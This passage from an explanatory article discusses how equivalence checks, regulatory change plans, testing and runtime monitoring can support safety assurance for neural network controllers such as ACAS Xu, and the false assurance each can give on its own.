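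Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that networks like those for ACAS Xu cannot be approved for use on aircraft unless engineers can exhaustively verify that the networks are safe. An equivalence proof would meet this standard only if the reference system had already met it and the proven equivalence was strong enough to ensure that the changed system is also safe.

Some regulators outside aviation let manufacturers specify changes in advance and make them later without a new review. The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the intended changes and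 how it will test them, and changes that follow an authorized plan need no new application.

An equivalence check would suit such a plan well. The plan could specify the reference version, region, tolerance and arithmetic in advance, so an engineer could not choose a more convenient tolerance after seeing the result.

### Useful evidence or false assurance?

Critics could point to ACAS Xu as a case of false assurance. For years, researchers proved properties of its individual networks, for example that a network commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran note that most of this work did not consider how the aircraft responds, and they found near-collisions in less than a minute. Someone who had read only the earlier proofs could easily have thought the system was safe. People could misread an ε-equivalence certificate in the same way, because it also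 covers only the networks and not the plant they control.

But testing alone can also give false assurance. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Batches averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when the altitude difference changed during the encounter. The same-altitude tests also found no near-collision in which the aircraft's own speed exceeded 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at almost 882. An engineer who relied on the random tests might have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

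An equivalence check can rule out rare differences between two controllers that random tests would probably miss. Tests of the complete system include the real arithmetic, delays and sensors, which the check leaves out. An engineer therefore needs both, and also needs separate evidence that the original controller is safe.

The check is most useful when the change should not affect behaviour, as with pruning or rounding, because the engineer then wants the output difference to be small. It is much less useful after retraining meant to correct the controller's behaviour, except in the parts of the region where behaviour should stay the same.

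Monitoring during use can test some of the remaining premises. A monitor can detect a reading outside the checked region, a late control action or a state that doesn't change as the plant model predicts. But as Mitra and colleagues point out, a monitor can use only the estimated state, not the true one. If a camera system gives a plausible but wrong position inside the region, checking whether the position is within the region's limits will not detect the error.
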